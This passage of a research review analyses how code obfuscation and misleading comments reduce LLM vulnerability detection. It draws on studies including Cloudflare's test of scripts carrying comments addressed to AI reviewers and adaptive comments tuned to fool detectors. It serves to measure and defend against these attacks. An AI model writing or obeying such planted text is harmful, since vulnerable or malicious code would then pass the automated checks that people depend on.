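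The 80% figure applies only to virtualisation in C and C++, and Li and colleagues don't say what it is a percentage of. The models found only 15% of the C flaws and 19% of the C++ flaws before any obfuscation, so they could not have lost 80% of all cases. The figure probably means that virtualisation hid about 80% of the flaws the models had found in the original files.

The detection rates of individual models support this reading. If a model's rate falls from 29% to 5%, it must now miss at least 24 of every 29 flaws it previously found, and more if it also finds some new ones.

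| Model | Language | Right type found, original | Right type found, virtualised | Least possible share hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | C | 17% | 1% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | C | 29% | 5% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | C | 16% | 3% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | C++ | 24% | 5% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Python | 24% | 19% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Solidity | 83% | 80% | 4% |

Obfuscation of all kinds hid about 18% of the flaws that models had found in Solidity code, while virtualisation hid about 80% of those they had found in C and C++. That 80% is only about 12% of all C and C++ cases, because the models had found so few flaws before obfuscation.

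Virtualisation hid 80% of the flaws found in C, which is not extreme given that the 12 versions together hid about 58%. It stands out more for revealing almost no previously missed flaws. DeepSeek-V3 found the right type in only 1% of the virtualised C files, so it can't have found new flaws in more than 1% of them, whereas obfuscation on average revealed a missed flaw in 7.1% of C cases.

Mixing in a second programming language came next, with a reported success rate of about 75%, again without a stated denominator. Its effect varied a good deal. When obfuscated C++ code called functions in another language, DeepSeek-R1's detection rate fell from 24% to 7%, which means it missed at least 71% of the flaws it had found before. In C, the rate fell from 29% to 16%, and it missed at least 45% of them.

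### Does heavier obfuscation do more harm?

Gülay and Yılmaz (2025) found a similar contrast between surface and deeper changes in *Mitigating information leakage in large language models*, which examined whether obfuscation could keep language models from finding weaknesses in a company's code. They tested GPT-4o mini on 400 vulnerable C and Python snippets covering 51 CWE types. Dead code and control-flow obfuscation reduced detection most, while changes to comments and names had little effect.

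The agreement doesn't extend to every kind of control-flow obfuscation. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, flattening, which hides the nesting of loops and branches, didn't reduce how often either DeepSeek model found the right vulnerability type overall in C files. DeepSeek-V3 found it in 22% of the flattened files and 17% of the originals, and DeepSeek-R1 in 30% and 29%.

Tests of code comprehension also give little support to a fixed ranking of obfuscations by difficulty. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) treats renaming as the easiest level, altered control flow as the second and the two together as the hardest. But in *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026), the order depended on the benchmark when Qwen2.5-7B predicted program outputs. On HumanEval-X, renaming cut its success rate from 76.5% to 40.2%, while control-flow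 flattening cut it only to 73.3%. On CruxEval-X, flattening cut the rate from 83.1% to 67.8%, and renaming cut it to 74.5%.

This may be because the two kinds of change remove different information. Renaming removes hints about what a function is for, which a small model may need to guess the output of a familiar exercise. Flattening keeps those hints but makes the steps harder to trace.

Stronger models lose little or no accuracy under the lighter obfuscation techniques, at least on short programs. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) had seven models translate small functions from four languages into Python, then ran the translations against tests. Obfuscation lowered GPT-4.1's success rate from 92.9% to 90.0%, while Qwen3-Coder-30B's rose from 88.3% to 90.5%. Weaker models often lost more, with Qwen2.5-Coder-14B falling from 71.8%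 to 59.6%.

These results don't carry over directly to detection, because a detector has to notice what the code fails to do, such as checking a slot number, while a translator has to reproduce what it does. Wen and colleagues also left out virtualisation. But a model that translates obfuscated code correctly has evidently understood much of it, so unreadable text alone doesn't explain any flaw it misses in such code. Nobody has yet repeated the virtualisation test on the leading models of late 2026, and the 80% figure may be out of date.

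### Better detection or more alarms?

Obfuscation looks even less harmful when any reported flaw counts as a detection. Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, reported some flaw in 39% of the original C files, which came from PrimeVul. After renaming, it did so in 80%. All of these files are vulnerable, so on a yes-or-no test its recall would have doubled. The stricter scores show what the extra reports contained:

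| Result for Qwen2.5-14B on C files | Original | Renamed |
|---|---|---|
| Reported any flaw | 39% | 80% |
| Reported the right type | 8% | about 17% |
| Reported only wrong types | 31% | about 63% |
| Share of reports that included the right type | about 21% | about 21% |

After renaming, the model named the right vulnerability type about twice as often, but it also raised about twice as many alarms, so a report was no more likely to be correct than before. This is consistent with unfamiliar names merely making the model more likely to call code vulnerable. If renaming had helped it recognize flaws, the share of correct reports should have risen.

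DeepSeek-V3 reported some flaw in 82% of the original C files and in 99% of the virtualised ones, but its reports of the right type fell from 17% to 1%. A test that only checked whether the model reported a flaw would have counted virtualisation, the most damaging technique in the study, as an improvement. The model may treat strange code as suspicious. It may also have found real flaws in the interpreter that virtualisation adds, rather than the flaw it was supposed to find.

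Only safe files could show whether false alarms rose as well, and neither Li and colleagues nor Gülay and Yılmaz included any.

Extra alarms can't explain every gain or loss. GPT-4o reported a flaw in almost every C file both before and after renaming, so it could hardly raise more alarms, yet the share of files where it reported the right type fell from 16% to 7%. With DeepSeek-V3, deleting the comments from C files raised the share of files with any report from 82% to 88%, and the share with the right type from 17% to 22%. Correct reports grew proportionally more than alarms, so this may be a real improvement, but five percentage points is only about seven files.

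The translation test gives clearer evidence that obfuscation can help a model, because a model can't pass it by flagging code as vulnerable. When Wen and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B obfuscated code, its success rate rose from 53.9% to 67.2%, though they don't establish why.

Unfamiliar text can also produce fewer alarms. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, replacing names and strings with neutral labels had this effect. Whether alarms rise or fall probably depends on the model and how its users have trained or prompted it.

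### Did the flaws survive the rewriting?

Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to obfuscate the code, giving it each file with a description of the technique and telling it to preserve the program's functionality. This let them cover four languages with one method, but a language model's output, unlike that of a well-built rule-based tool, is not guaranteed to behave like the original code. They report checking every obfuscated file by hand and correcting the errors, but they don't mention compiling the files or running tests.

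The 565 originals contain about 100,000 lines of code. The 12 obfuscated versions of each come to about 1.2 million lines in total, assuming that the rewriting left their length unchanged. Some errors very likely remained, because it is hard to check so much code by eye when all of it was written to be hard to read.

Results from simpler settings suggest that rewriting code often breaks it. Many of the published edits that Hort and colleagues inspected changed what the code did, even though the edits followed fixed rules. *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?* (Feng et al., 2025) reports that when a fine-tuned Codestral model was given programs with obfuscated arithmetic, only 26 of 34 output files compiled with one kind of training and 25 of 34 with another. GPT-4o's error rate could be much lower, since it is a different model and had a different task, but nobody can tell without compiling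 the files. Full encoding, the most disruptive method that Gülay and Yılmaz tried, was impractical because it broke so much of the code's functionality.

Rule-based tools can do better. Feng et al. cite a version of control-flow flattening, for the C compiler CompCert, that is formally proven to preserve a program's behaviour.

Obfuscation may remove a program's vulnerability even if the program still works. *Towards Making Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detectors Robust* (2021) treats preserving the program's behaviour and preserving its vulnerability as separate requirements. It relies on a transformation tool, Tigress, for the first and on manual examination to confirm the second. For example, suppose a rewritten version of `set_score` stores the scores in a structure that rejects invalid slots. It gives the same results as the original for slots 0 to 9, so it would pass any ordinary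 test. But a call with slot 5000 no longer corrupts memory, so a detector that calls the new version safe is correct.

Virtualisation seems especially prone to this problem because it replaces nearly all of the original code, including the code that handles memory. C and C++ programs manage memory directly, and the largest losses occurred in those two languages. An unknown part of the 80% could therefore come from flaws that the rewriting removed.

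Li and colleagues found that models were more likely to miss a flaw when obfuscation had made the code simpler than when it had made it more complex. They suggest that simplification removes context the models rely on. It's also possible that GPT-4o shortened some files by leaving out code, including the vulnerable lines. Compiling the simplified files and running each with an input that triggers the original flaw would show which explanation is right.

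## Can misleading comments hide a vulnerability?

Misleading comments can hide a vulnerability from some detectors, but published results differ on how often. In a test of eight models, comments written in advance to make vulnerable code look safe had no significant effect. Other experiments found large effects, especially when the attacker could revise the comments after seeing the detector's answers. The comments in these experiments were readable statements, unlike the optimised gibberish that Sun and colleagues used.

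### Why a detector might need comments

Compilers ignore ordinary comments, so an attacker can change them without breaking the program or fixing the vulnerability.

Comments can also describe code that the detector has not seen. In `set_score`, for example, a programmer might comment that every caller checks the slot number first. Someone who reads only the function can't tell whether this is true. Ignoring all comments would prevent false ones from misleading the detector, but it would also remove any accurate information they contain about the unseen code.

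True comments help models with related tasks, though not always. In *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026), a model trained on commented code produced exactly the right fix for 2.8% of bugs when the test code had no comments and for 9.8% when it had them. *Learning Generalizable Multimodal Representations for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes a detector that learns from automatically generated comments, on the grounds that they express a function's purpose, which can be hard to infer from the code. In *Fine-Tuning Code Language Models to Detect Cross-Language Bugs* (2025), comments improved most models' detection of bugs in programs that mix languages, but one model's recall fell from 82.4% to 77.5%.

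*LLMs as Validators for Cross-Chain Bridges* (Rahman and Sakib, 2026) tested five open models on the code of a bridge, a program that moves assets between blockchains. The study used four vulnerable versions of the code, each with one planted flaw. The models diagnosed the flaw correctly 24% of the time without comments and 60% of the time with the original comments. Some of those comments described the flaw, so part of the gain came from reading the answer. The result shows that models can rely heavily on comments, but not that comments help them find a flaw nobody has noticed.

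### Thornton's test of eight models

For *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 vulnerable programs: 50 in Python, 30 in JavaScript and 20 in Java. Most are 15 to 60 lines long. Each contains one known flaw, and Thornton confirmed that static analysis tools could detect it.

Every program came in several versions with identical code and different comments. One version had no comments, while others had accurate, neutral, mildly misleading or adversarial ones. Thornton wrote the adversarial comments to persuade a reviewer that the code was safe, and used the same ones for every model. Five commercial and three open models then reviewed the programs.

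The table compares the version without comments to the adversarial version. "Newly missed" counts flaws that a model found without comments and missed with them, and "newly found" counts the reverse. The intervals in the last column follow from these counts.

| Model | Found without comments | Found with adversarial comments | Newly missed | Newly found | Change in miss rate (points) | Approximate 95% interval |
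|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 | +1 | −1.0 to 3.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 | +1 | −3.4 to 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 | 0 | −5.6 to 5.6 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 | −4 | −8.7 to 0.7 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 | +4 | −2.9 to 10.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 | +1 | −8.4 to 10.4 |
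| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 | −2 | −11.2 to 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 | −5 | −15.5 to 5.5 |

None of the changes was significant by McNemar's test (all p > 0.21). Across all eight models, the adversarial comments came with 48 new misses and 53 new detections. If the comments had a strong general tendency to hide flaws, new misses would far outnumber new detections.

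The comments may still have misled models on particular programs. Three commercial models all missed the authorisation flaw in one Java program when it contained adversarial comments. Several other flaws, including one that depends on timing, were missed by most of the models whatever the comments said.

Mildly misleading comments lowered detection for all five commercial models, by between 0.9 and 4.1 percentage points. This small effect may be real, since it appeared in every model, but the five results aren't independent because the models read the same programs. Accurate comments, which included explicit warnings about the flaw, raised detection by at most three points. The commercial models already found about nine in ten flaws, so they had little room to improve.

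Thornton also tried three more elaborate kinds of deceptive comments, but only on the first 30 programs, which were easier than the rest. Without any comments, the commercial models found 98.0% of the flaws in those 30 programs and 90.5% of the flaws in the other 70. Detection appeared to rise by 2 to 11 points with the elaborate comments, but Thornton attributes most of this rise to the easier programs and concludes that elaborate deception works no better than simple deception. That conclusion rests on a small and unusually easy sample, which contained no Java.

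### Effects the test could have missed

A result that isn't significant doesn't establish that the effect is zero. If a model reads *n* programs, newly misses *b* flaws and newly finds *c*, its miss rate changes by *d* = (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and an approximate 95% interval is

*d* ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

For Llama 3.3, with *b* = 12, *c* = 11 and *n* = 100, the interval runs from −8.4 to 10.4 points. The data are compatible with no effect and with ten more misses per hundred vulnerabilities. Thornton treats a five-point rise in misses as the smallest that matters in practice, and the intervals for six of the eight models include larger rises.

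Thornton calculates that the test had a better than 99% chance of detecting a ten-point effect. The calculation assumes that comments can cause misses but not new detections. That is roughly true for Claude Opus 4.6, which changed one verdict, but not for the open models, which each changed between 22 and 29 verdicts, in both directions. If the comments had made one of these models miss 20 flaws it had otherwise found and find 10 it had otherwise missed, its miss rate would have risen by ten points, but the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of about 0.10.

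Smaller effects were even harder to detect. If a model changes only five verdicts, all of them new misses, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, which is not significant.

Pooling the five commercial models gives a more precise estimate, with 14 new misses and 13 new detections in 473 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, this would rule out an average increase in the miss rate of more than about 2.4 percentage points. They aren't quite independent, but these comments seem unlikely to have a large average effect on these models. An effect of several points remains possible for the open models.

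Thornton ran each model on each program once, and the answers vary somewhat at random, so some of the changed verdicts are probably due to chance.

### What counted as a detection

Thornton credited a model with finding a flaw if its answer contained at least one word from a list for that type of vulnerability. This method could miss a correct answer that was worded unusually. It could also credit a model that called the code safe but repeated a listed word from the comment.

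Thornton audited 74 answers from two models. Among the 14 that responded to the elaborate comments, one had received credit only for echoing the comment (7.1%, 95% interval 0% to 20.7%). Such errors would mostly inflate detection under adversarial comments, and so hide some of the harm, because a program without comments gives the model no comment to echo. Thornton argues instead that the errors cancel out, because the same keywords apply with and without comments. If 7% of the answers in the main comparison had received credit this way, they could have concealed a rise of seven percentage points in the miss rate, which is larger than any change in the table.

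The test also contained no safe programs, so some of the stability that Thornton found may reflect a general tendency to report flaws, like the one Cichoń and Dmitruk observed in GPT-5.2. A model that lists many possible flaws would often include the right keyword, whether or not the code had comments.

False comments may have been unusually easy to detect in these programs. A short, self-contained program can show the whole flaw, such as a database query that includes a user's text, so a model can check a comment against the code. By contrast, none of the vulnerable functions that Risse and colleagues examined could be confirmed as vulnerable from its own code alone.

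### Cloudflare's test on malicious scripts

In March 2026, Cloudflare, which runs customers' scripts on its network, found scripts containing thousands of lines of comments addressed to AI reviewers. Users had tried to run VPN and proxy services through the network, apparently hoping the comments would get their scripts past its automatic checks. Attackers are already trying the technique, although these scripts were not vulnerable programs.

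Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) tested seven models on 100 scripts that the company's researchers had confirmed as malicious or abusive. The researchers added varying numbers of misleading comments to the scripts and made 18,400 model calls in total. The report doesn't name the models but divides them into cheaper, faster ones and flagship ones.

The models had to decide whether a script was malicious, not whether it contained a vulnerability, and code can have either property without the other. Malice also depends on the author's intent, so a comment about the script's purpose is more relevant to judging malice than to determining whether a bounds check is missing.

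The effect depended on the model and the number of comments. One cheaper model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67% with a modest number of misleading comments, but recovered towards its original level with a thousand or more. Another cheaper model flagged 91% of the scripts when they had that many comments, apparently because it treated the repetition as suspicious. One flagship model's detection rate hardly changed with small numbers of comments and rose from 67% to 76% with a thousand.

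Cloudflare concludes that the share of the file made up of comments matters more than their number. Average detection was 67.3% without added comments, 53.3% when comments were a tiny share of the script, and 99% when they were a large share. However, the same comments make up a smaller share of a larger script, and script size had a much stronger effect on detection. The models detected nearly all scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those over three megabytes, regardless of comments. The low rate for scripts with a tiny share of comments may therefore be partly or wholly due to their size. Comparing each script with its own uncommented version would separate the two effects.

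All 100 scripts were malicious, so the rise to 91% could mean that the model got better at detecting malicious code or that it was more likely to flag any script with so many comments. Cloudflare acknowledges that its researchers generated the comments with a program, which may have made them cruder than an attacker's own, and that they shortened 47 of the scripts to fit the models' input limits.

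Some flagship models stopped answering in the required format at the highest comment volumes. Cloudflare excluded malformed answers when it calculated detection rates by share of comments, although an automatic check that received one might let the script through.

### Misleading text in other tasks

*CodeCrash* (2025) found much larger effects on a different task, predicting the output of short programs. It tested 17 models on 1,279 questions from two existing benchmarks. Misleading comments lowered accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on average when the models answered without step-by-step reasoning. Comments with an incorrect hint about the answer lowered it by 11.1 points.

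Step-by-step reasoning reduced the average relative loss from 24% to 15% for misleading comments and from 20% to 6% for incorrect hints. Telling the models to ignore comments made little difference when they answered directly. On one benchmark, misleading comments lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 64.5% to 45.7%, and adding the instruction raised it only to 45.9%.

Misleading comments did not lower accuracy on every task. When the models had to find an input that produces a given output, ordinary misleading comments did no harm on average, but incorrect hints cut accuracy by a fifth in relative terms. Such a question can have several right answers, and some comments happened to lead the models to an easy one.

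Thornton suggests that detectors resist misleading comments better because they recognise known patterns of vulnerable code, while predicting an output requires the model to follow the whole program. Models may also have learned from their training data that comments are often wrong. Both explanations are plausible, but Thornton tested neither. The models in *CodeCrash* were also older, and its tasks had exact answers, so no model could gain credit by repeating a keyword.

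### Fixed text can also affect vulnerability detection

Two experiments on real C and C++ functions make it harder to conclude that detectors in general resist misleading text. Both used fixed text and real vulnerabilities, although neither put the text in comments.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave models functions from PrimeVul with notes from a static analyser. Some notes falsely stated that the code contained a check that was actually missing. Compared with true notes about the same operations, the false ones lowered deepseek-chat's recall from 75% to 64%. Four of seven other models lost between 13 and 19 points of recall. False alarms on repaired functions did not significantly lower any model's accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it.

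The models could often have caught the false assurances too. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. During a normal review, it disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances. Comments saying that a check exists seem to have led the model to stop looking.

These losses probably overstate the effect of a comment with the same content. The prompt described the analysis as exact, which gave the notes more authority than a comment usually has. The losses were also measured against true notes rather than no notes. True notes had raised deepseek-chat's recall by about six points (not a significant gain), so compared with no notes, the false ones may have lowered it by only about half of the 11 points.

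In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested three of the models that Thornton used: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3. They left the code unchanged and varied what the prompt stated about it, such as the result of an earlier automated check. When that result was "vulnerable" rather than "safe", Llama 3.3's recall on C and C++ was 40.9 points higher, and its false-alarm rate was 44.6 points higher. The "vulnerable" result made the model more likely to flag code, but no better at telling vulnerable functions from safe ones. GPT-5.2's recall was instead 9.3 points lower when the earlier result was "vulnerable".

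A small net change can also hide many changed verdicts. When Shahriar and colleagues varied the stated author of the code, Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall changed by less than one point, but 27 verdicts on vulnerable functions changed, 12 in one direction and 15 in the other. They interpret this as two opposing effects of the text. Chance could also explain some of these changes, as well as some of the 12 new misses and 11 new detections that Thornton recorded for Llama 3.3.

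### Why the studies disagree

In the ALIBI study of July 2026, misleading comments revised in response to the detector overturned most correct verdicts. Isolating or filtering comments outside the detector generally worked better as a defense than telling the detector to distrust them. The comments Thornton tested had no significant effect, but the two results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies used different measures.

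Thornton reports the net change in misses, not the attack success rate. Thornton's counts give an attack success rate of 1% to 7% for the commercial models and 14% to 23% for the open ones, broadly similar to the 3% to 17% for a fixed comment in ALIBI.

That makes adaptation the most likely reason for most of the gap. An attacker who sees the detector's answers can drop comments that fail and improve those that nearly work. But this attacker also gets more attempts, so some of the benefit may come from chance rather than from what the attacker learned.

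Differences between models probably matter too, but they can't explain everything, because Llama 3.3's results barely changed on average in Thornton's test but changed a great deal in Shahriar and colleagues' test. How readily a model flags code also affects the result. Liu and Gao found that false notes hardly changed the answers of kimi-k2.6 in either direction, and that model judged only 22% of repaired functions safe.

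The task and the scoring could each explain some of the remaining difference, though how much is unknown. Thornton's programs were short and largely self-contained, which makes false comments easier to check. The keyword scoring may have counted some successful deceptions as detections.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

One experiment could test these explanations together, using the same detectors and functions throughout and changing one thing at a time.

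| Possible explanation | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Comments written in advance against comments revised after each answer, with the same number of attempts | Revised comments hide more flaws |
| Model | The same comments and functions on every detector | Some detectors lose far more than others |
| Task | Self-contained programs against functions that depend on other code | The loss is larger when the detector can't see the other code |
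| Scoring | Keywords against graders who don't know which comments the model saw | Keywords show a smaller loss on the same answers |

The equal number of attempts matters most, because extra attempts alone would favour the revised comments.

Each function should also appear in its repaired form, to expose detectors that flag everything. A version with neutral comments of the same length would show how much of the change comes from simply adding text. Liu and Gao's design includes another useful control, a true statement about the same part of the code. Scoring could follow Rahman and Sakib, who had two language models grade the answers without being shown the experimental condition and gave credit only for a correct diagnosis. Several runs on the unchanged code would show how often verdicts change by chance.

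The experiment would need more than 100 functions. If a share *q* of the verdicts on *n* functions changes and the net effect is small, the 95% interval extends about 1.96 × √(*q*/*n*) on either side of the estimate. Measuring an effect to within three percentage points would therefore take about 430 vulnerable functions for a detector that changes 10% of its verdicts, and about 980 for one that changes 23%, as Llama 3.3 did. The 435 pairs in the PrimeVul test set that Shahriar and colleagues used would be just enough for detectors that change about 10% of their verdicts.

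## Which types of vulnerability are most affected?

Detectors are better at finding memory errors and other flaws with simple, recurring patterns than at finding access-control flaws, at least when they can see the surrounding code. It is much less clear which types are easiest to hide by editing the code. Studies often treat these as one question, although the answers can differ. A type is difficult if detectors miss many examples of it in unedited code, and fragile if edits make detectors miss many examples they had found. For example, if a detector finds only 10 of 100 missing authorisation checks but still finds all 10 after every edit, that type is difficult for the detector, but there is no evidence that it is fragile.

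### Clean code with the surrounding program

*Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed comparison of vulnerability types on clean code. Six of the researchers also worked on the obfuscation study. Their test, called CORRECT, gives a model a vulnerable or repaired function and the other functions, macros and type definitions that the function uses. This context averages about 13,000 tokens, more than eight times the length of the function.

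To compare vulnerability types, researchers sorted 400 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions into the ten broadest CWE categories and tested 13 models on them. The table gives the best F1 score any model achieved in each category.

| Category | Share of known flaws | Pairs tested | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-682, incorrect calculation, such as integer overflow | 5.8% | 50 | 0.713 |
| CWE-664, improper control of resources, such as out-of-bounds reads | 56.2% | 50 | 0.700 |
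| CWE-691, poor control of program flow, such as infinite loops | 5.8% | 50 | 0.681 |
| CWE-710, breach of coding standards, such as null-pointer dereference | 7.7% | 50 | 0.667 |
| CWE-284, improper access control | 6.8% | 50 | 0.605 |
| CWE-707, improper neutralisation of input, such as SQL injection | 7.3% | 50 | 0.605 |
| CWE-435, faulty interaction between components | 0.5% | 10 | 0.556 |
| CWE-693, failure of a protection mechanism | 2.5% | 30 | 0.524 |
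| CWE-703, poor handling of exceptional conditions | 7.0% | 50 | 0.479 |
| CWE-697, incorrect comparison | 0.5% | 10 | 0.400 |

These scores are stricter than those of a yes-or-no test. A model got credit for flagging a vulnerable function only if GPT-4o judged that the model's explanation identified the real cause. A detector that flags every function without identifying the cause would therefore score far below the 0.67 it gets on a yes-or-no test.

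Li and colleagues conclude that models do well on common types with fixed patterns and struggle with rare ones, but the evidence for the claim about rare types is thin. Li and colleagues count poor handling of exceptional conditions as rare because it involves unusual situations, but it accounts for 7.0% of known flaws, more than incorrect calculation or improper access control. Without it, the rare group has only 50 pairs.

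Scores based on ten pairs are unstable. If a model finds 3 of 10 vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 2 of the 10 repaired ones, its F1 is 6/15 = 0.40, the same as the score for incorrect comparison. One more detection would raise it to 8/16 = 0.50. Picking the best of 13 models also tends to inflate the scores, because the winner is often partly lucky, and luck matters more with fewer pairs.

Even 50 pairs leave a lot of uncertainty. A model that finds 30 of 50 vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 6 of the 50 repaired ones has an F1 of 60/86 = 0.70, with a 95% interval of about ±0.11. The gap between 0.700 for resource control and 0.605 for access control could therefore be due to chance. However, the four categories with the highest scores were also the only ones in which larger models did clearly better than smaller ones, which suggests that the difference is real.

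Differences between vulnerability types may not show up if the detector can't see enough code. When Li and colleagues tested models on isolated functions with yes-or-no scoring, most were only 50% to 55% accurate. They cite Steenhoek and colleagues, who found nearly random results for every type. DeepSeek-R1 reached 67% in CORRECT, but CORRECT changes the scoring as well as adding context, so the gain can't be attributed to context alone.

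The prompts in CORRECT also described the type of flaw to look for and marked the relevant statements, so the models had to judge suspicious code but didn't have to find it. A vulnerability type that is easy to judge but hard to find would look easier to detect in this test than in a real code review.

### The same types in short programs

Commercial models found almost every injection flaw in the short programs that Thornton wrote. The table gives the models' detection rates on versions without comments, with the number of programs in brackets.

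| Category | Python | JavaScript | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | 98% (13) | 89% (11) | 100% (9) |
| Cryptography | 100% (7) | 100% (1) | 50% (4) |
| Access control | no programs | 95% (4) | 75% (4) |
| Logic flaws | 92% (8) | 80% (4) | no programs |
| Input validation | 70% (2) | no programs | 92% (3) |

At first sight these rates can't be compared with the best F1 of 0.605 for the category that includes injection in CORRECT. However, an F1 score limits what the recall can have been. Solving the F1 formula from the discussion of UniXcoder for recall, with FPR again standing for the false-alarm rate, gives

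recall = F1 × (1 + FPR) / (2 − F1) ≈ 0.43 × (1 + FPR).

The best model in CORRECT would have had a recall of about 48% if its false-alarm rate had been 10%, and at most 87% if it had wrongly flagged every repaired function. The detection rate was therefore lower than on Thornton's programs, whatever the false-alarm rate. Thornton tested newer models and used more lenient keyword scoring. Thornton's programs were also self-contained, whereas in a real project the path from a user's input to a database query may run through many functions.

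The commercial models did worst on Java, where their detection rate was 13 percentage points lower than for Python. Thornton attributes this to particular kinds of flaw rather than to the language, because the models found every injection flaw in Java. This is plausible, but the low rates for cryptography and access control are based on only eight programs.

Thornton also lists flaws that several of the five commercial models missed even without misleading comments:

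- Four models missed a timing leak in Python, in which the time a login check takes reveals something about the secret.
- Three missed a race condition in Python. The program checks whether an action is allowed and then performs it, but the situation can change in between.
- Three missed a Java flaw in which authorisation rules that are each correct combine to let the wrong person in.
- Two missed a cryptographic weakness that requires knowledge of Java's own cryptography library.

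The first three counts conflict with another result in the same paper. Those programs are numbers 11, 9 and 20 of the benchmark, and the list gives them ten misses in total. Yet Thornton's detection rates for the first 30 programs imply only three misses across all five models. Thornton also states that the first 30 programs include no Java, although number 20 is listed as Java. Race conditions and timing leaks may well be difficult to detect, but these figures can't establish that.

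### Are rare types harder?

One type can be more common than another and still be harder to detect. Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025), in *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, gave six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, complete files and asked them to find the lines that caused a given type of flaw. They used more than 750 vulnerable files and as many repaired ones, covering three types:

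- cross-site scripting (CWE-79), in which a website inserts a user's text into a page in a way that lets other visitors' browsers run it as code
- SQL injection (CWE-89)
- path traversal (CWE-22), in which a file name supplied by a user leads outside the intended folder

The models were more likely to miss cross-site scripting than path traversal, although cross-site scripting is more common. This contradicts a suggestion by Zhou and colleagues, cited by Sovrano and colleagues, that models are worse at finding less common types such as path traversal. It also seems to conflict with CORRECT's finding that rare types are harder to detect.

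The conflict with CORRECT is smaller than it looks. All three types are common, and path traversal is rare only compared with cross-site scripting. The CWE hierarchy also places path traversal under CWE-664, which had a best F1 of 0.700 in CORRECT, and the other two types under CWE-707, which had a best F1 of 0.605. Path traversal thus belongs to the easier category in both studies. This could be a coincidence, because CWE-664 covers more than half of all known flaws, many of them memory errors.

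Both studies measured how common each type is among published vulnerabilities. If models learn to recognise types from examples, the relevant frequency is the one in their training data, which neither study measured.

File length can also make a vulnerability type look harder to detect than it is. Sovrano and colleagues found that models tend to miss flaws near the end of large files, regardless of type. They confirmed this by moving the same vulnerable lines within files of different sizes. Splitting files into smaller pieces raised recall by more than 37% on average. If one type occurs mostly in long files and another in short ones, a simple comparison won't separate the effect of length from the effect of type.

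Finally, the ranking may depend on the model. Thornton cites Lin and Mohaisen's comparison of models on Java and C/C++ as evidence that different models have different strengths. The best scores in CORRECT don't show these differences, because each category's best score can come from a different model.

### More flips, lower flip rate

In the obfuscation study, Li and colleagues examined which vulnerability types had the most changed verdicts. Memory errors, access-control flaws and unchecked low-level calls, where a smart contract ignores a failed call, ranked high among both the detections lost after obfuscation and those gained. The memory errors included out-of-bounds reads and writes, use-after-free and null-pointer dereference. Li and colleagues also highlighted reentrancy, where a contract calls outside code before updating its own records, so the outside code can call back and repeat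 a payment.

A ranking by number of changed verdicts doesn't show which types are most fragile. The number of flips also depends on how many samples of a type the test contains and how many of them the detector found to begin with. Here is an invented example:

| | SQL injection | Missing authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable samples | 200 | 50 |
| Detected on clean code | 160 | 10 |
| Flips after an edit | 32 | 5 |
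| Flips as a share of all samples | 16% | 10% |
| Flips as a share of detected samples | 20% | 50% |

SQL injection has more than six times as many flips as missing authorisation, but each detection of missing authorisation is two and a half times as likely to flip. Dividing flips by all samples corrects for the larger number of SQL injection samples, but it still wrongly ranks SQL injection as more affected, because the detector had missed most of the authorisation flaws before the edit and so they could not flip.

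A company that wants to know how many more flaws will go undetected can use the number of flips, provided its own code has a similar mix of vulnerability types. The share of detected samples that flip is more useful for judging whether to trust a detector's resistance on a particular type.

The obfuscation study contains a real example of the same reversal. In Solidity, models lost 2,475 detections across nine vulnerability types, or 275 per type. In C, they lost about 2,160 across 119 types, or 18 per type. The average Solidity type therefore had 15 times as many losses, but models lost about 18% of the flaws they had found in Solidity, compared with 58% in C.

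The number of files per type was also uneven. Li and colleagues limited each type to five files per language in C, C++ and Python, but not in Solidity, which averaged 14 files per type. The 143 C files cover 119 types, so at least 95 types had only one file. A type with five C files could have five times as many changed verdicts as most others without being any more fragile.

The overlap between the two lists may also reflect the number of files of each type. A type with many files has more chances for both losses and gains, so it tends to rank high on both lists even if its verdicts are no less stable than average. Unstable verdicts could produce the same overlap. Distinguishing the two explanations would require dividing each type's losses by the number of flaws initially detected, and its gains by the number initially missed.

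### How the type interacts with the edit

Sun and colleagues calculated the attack success rate for each combination of vulnerability type and edit. They included only flaws that the model had detected, which is the right denominator for measuring fragility. They describe the variation between types as modest, but their chart's caption refers to strong interactions between types and edits. The chart shows the rates as colours, and the text gives no figures for individual types.

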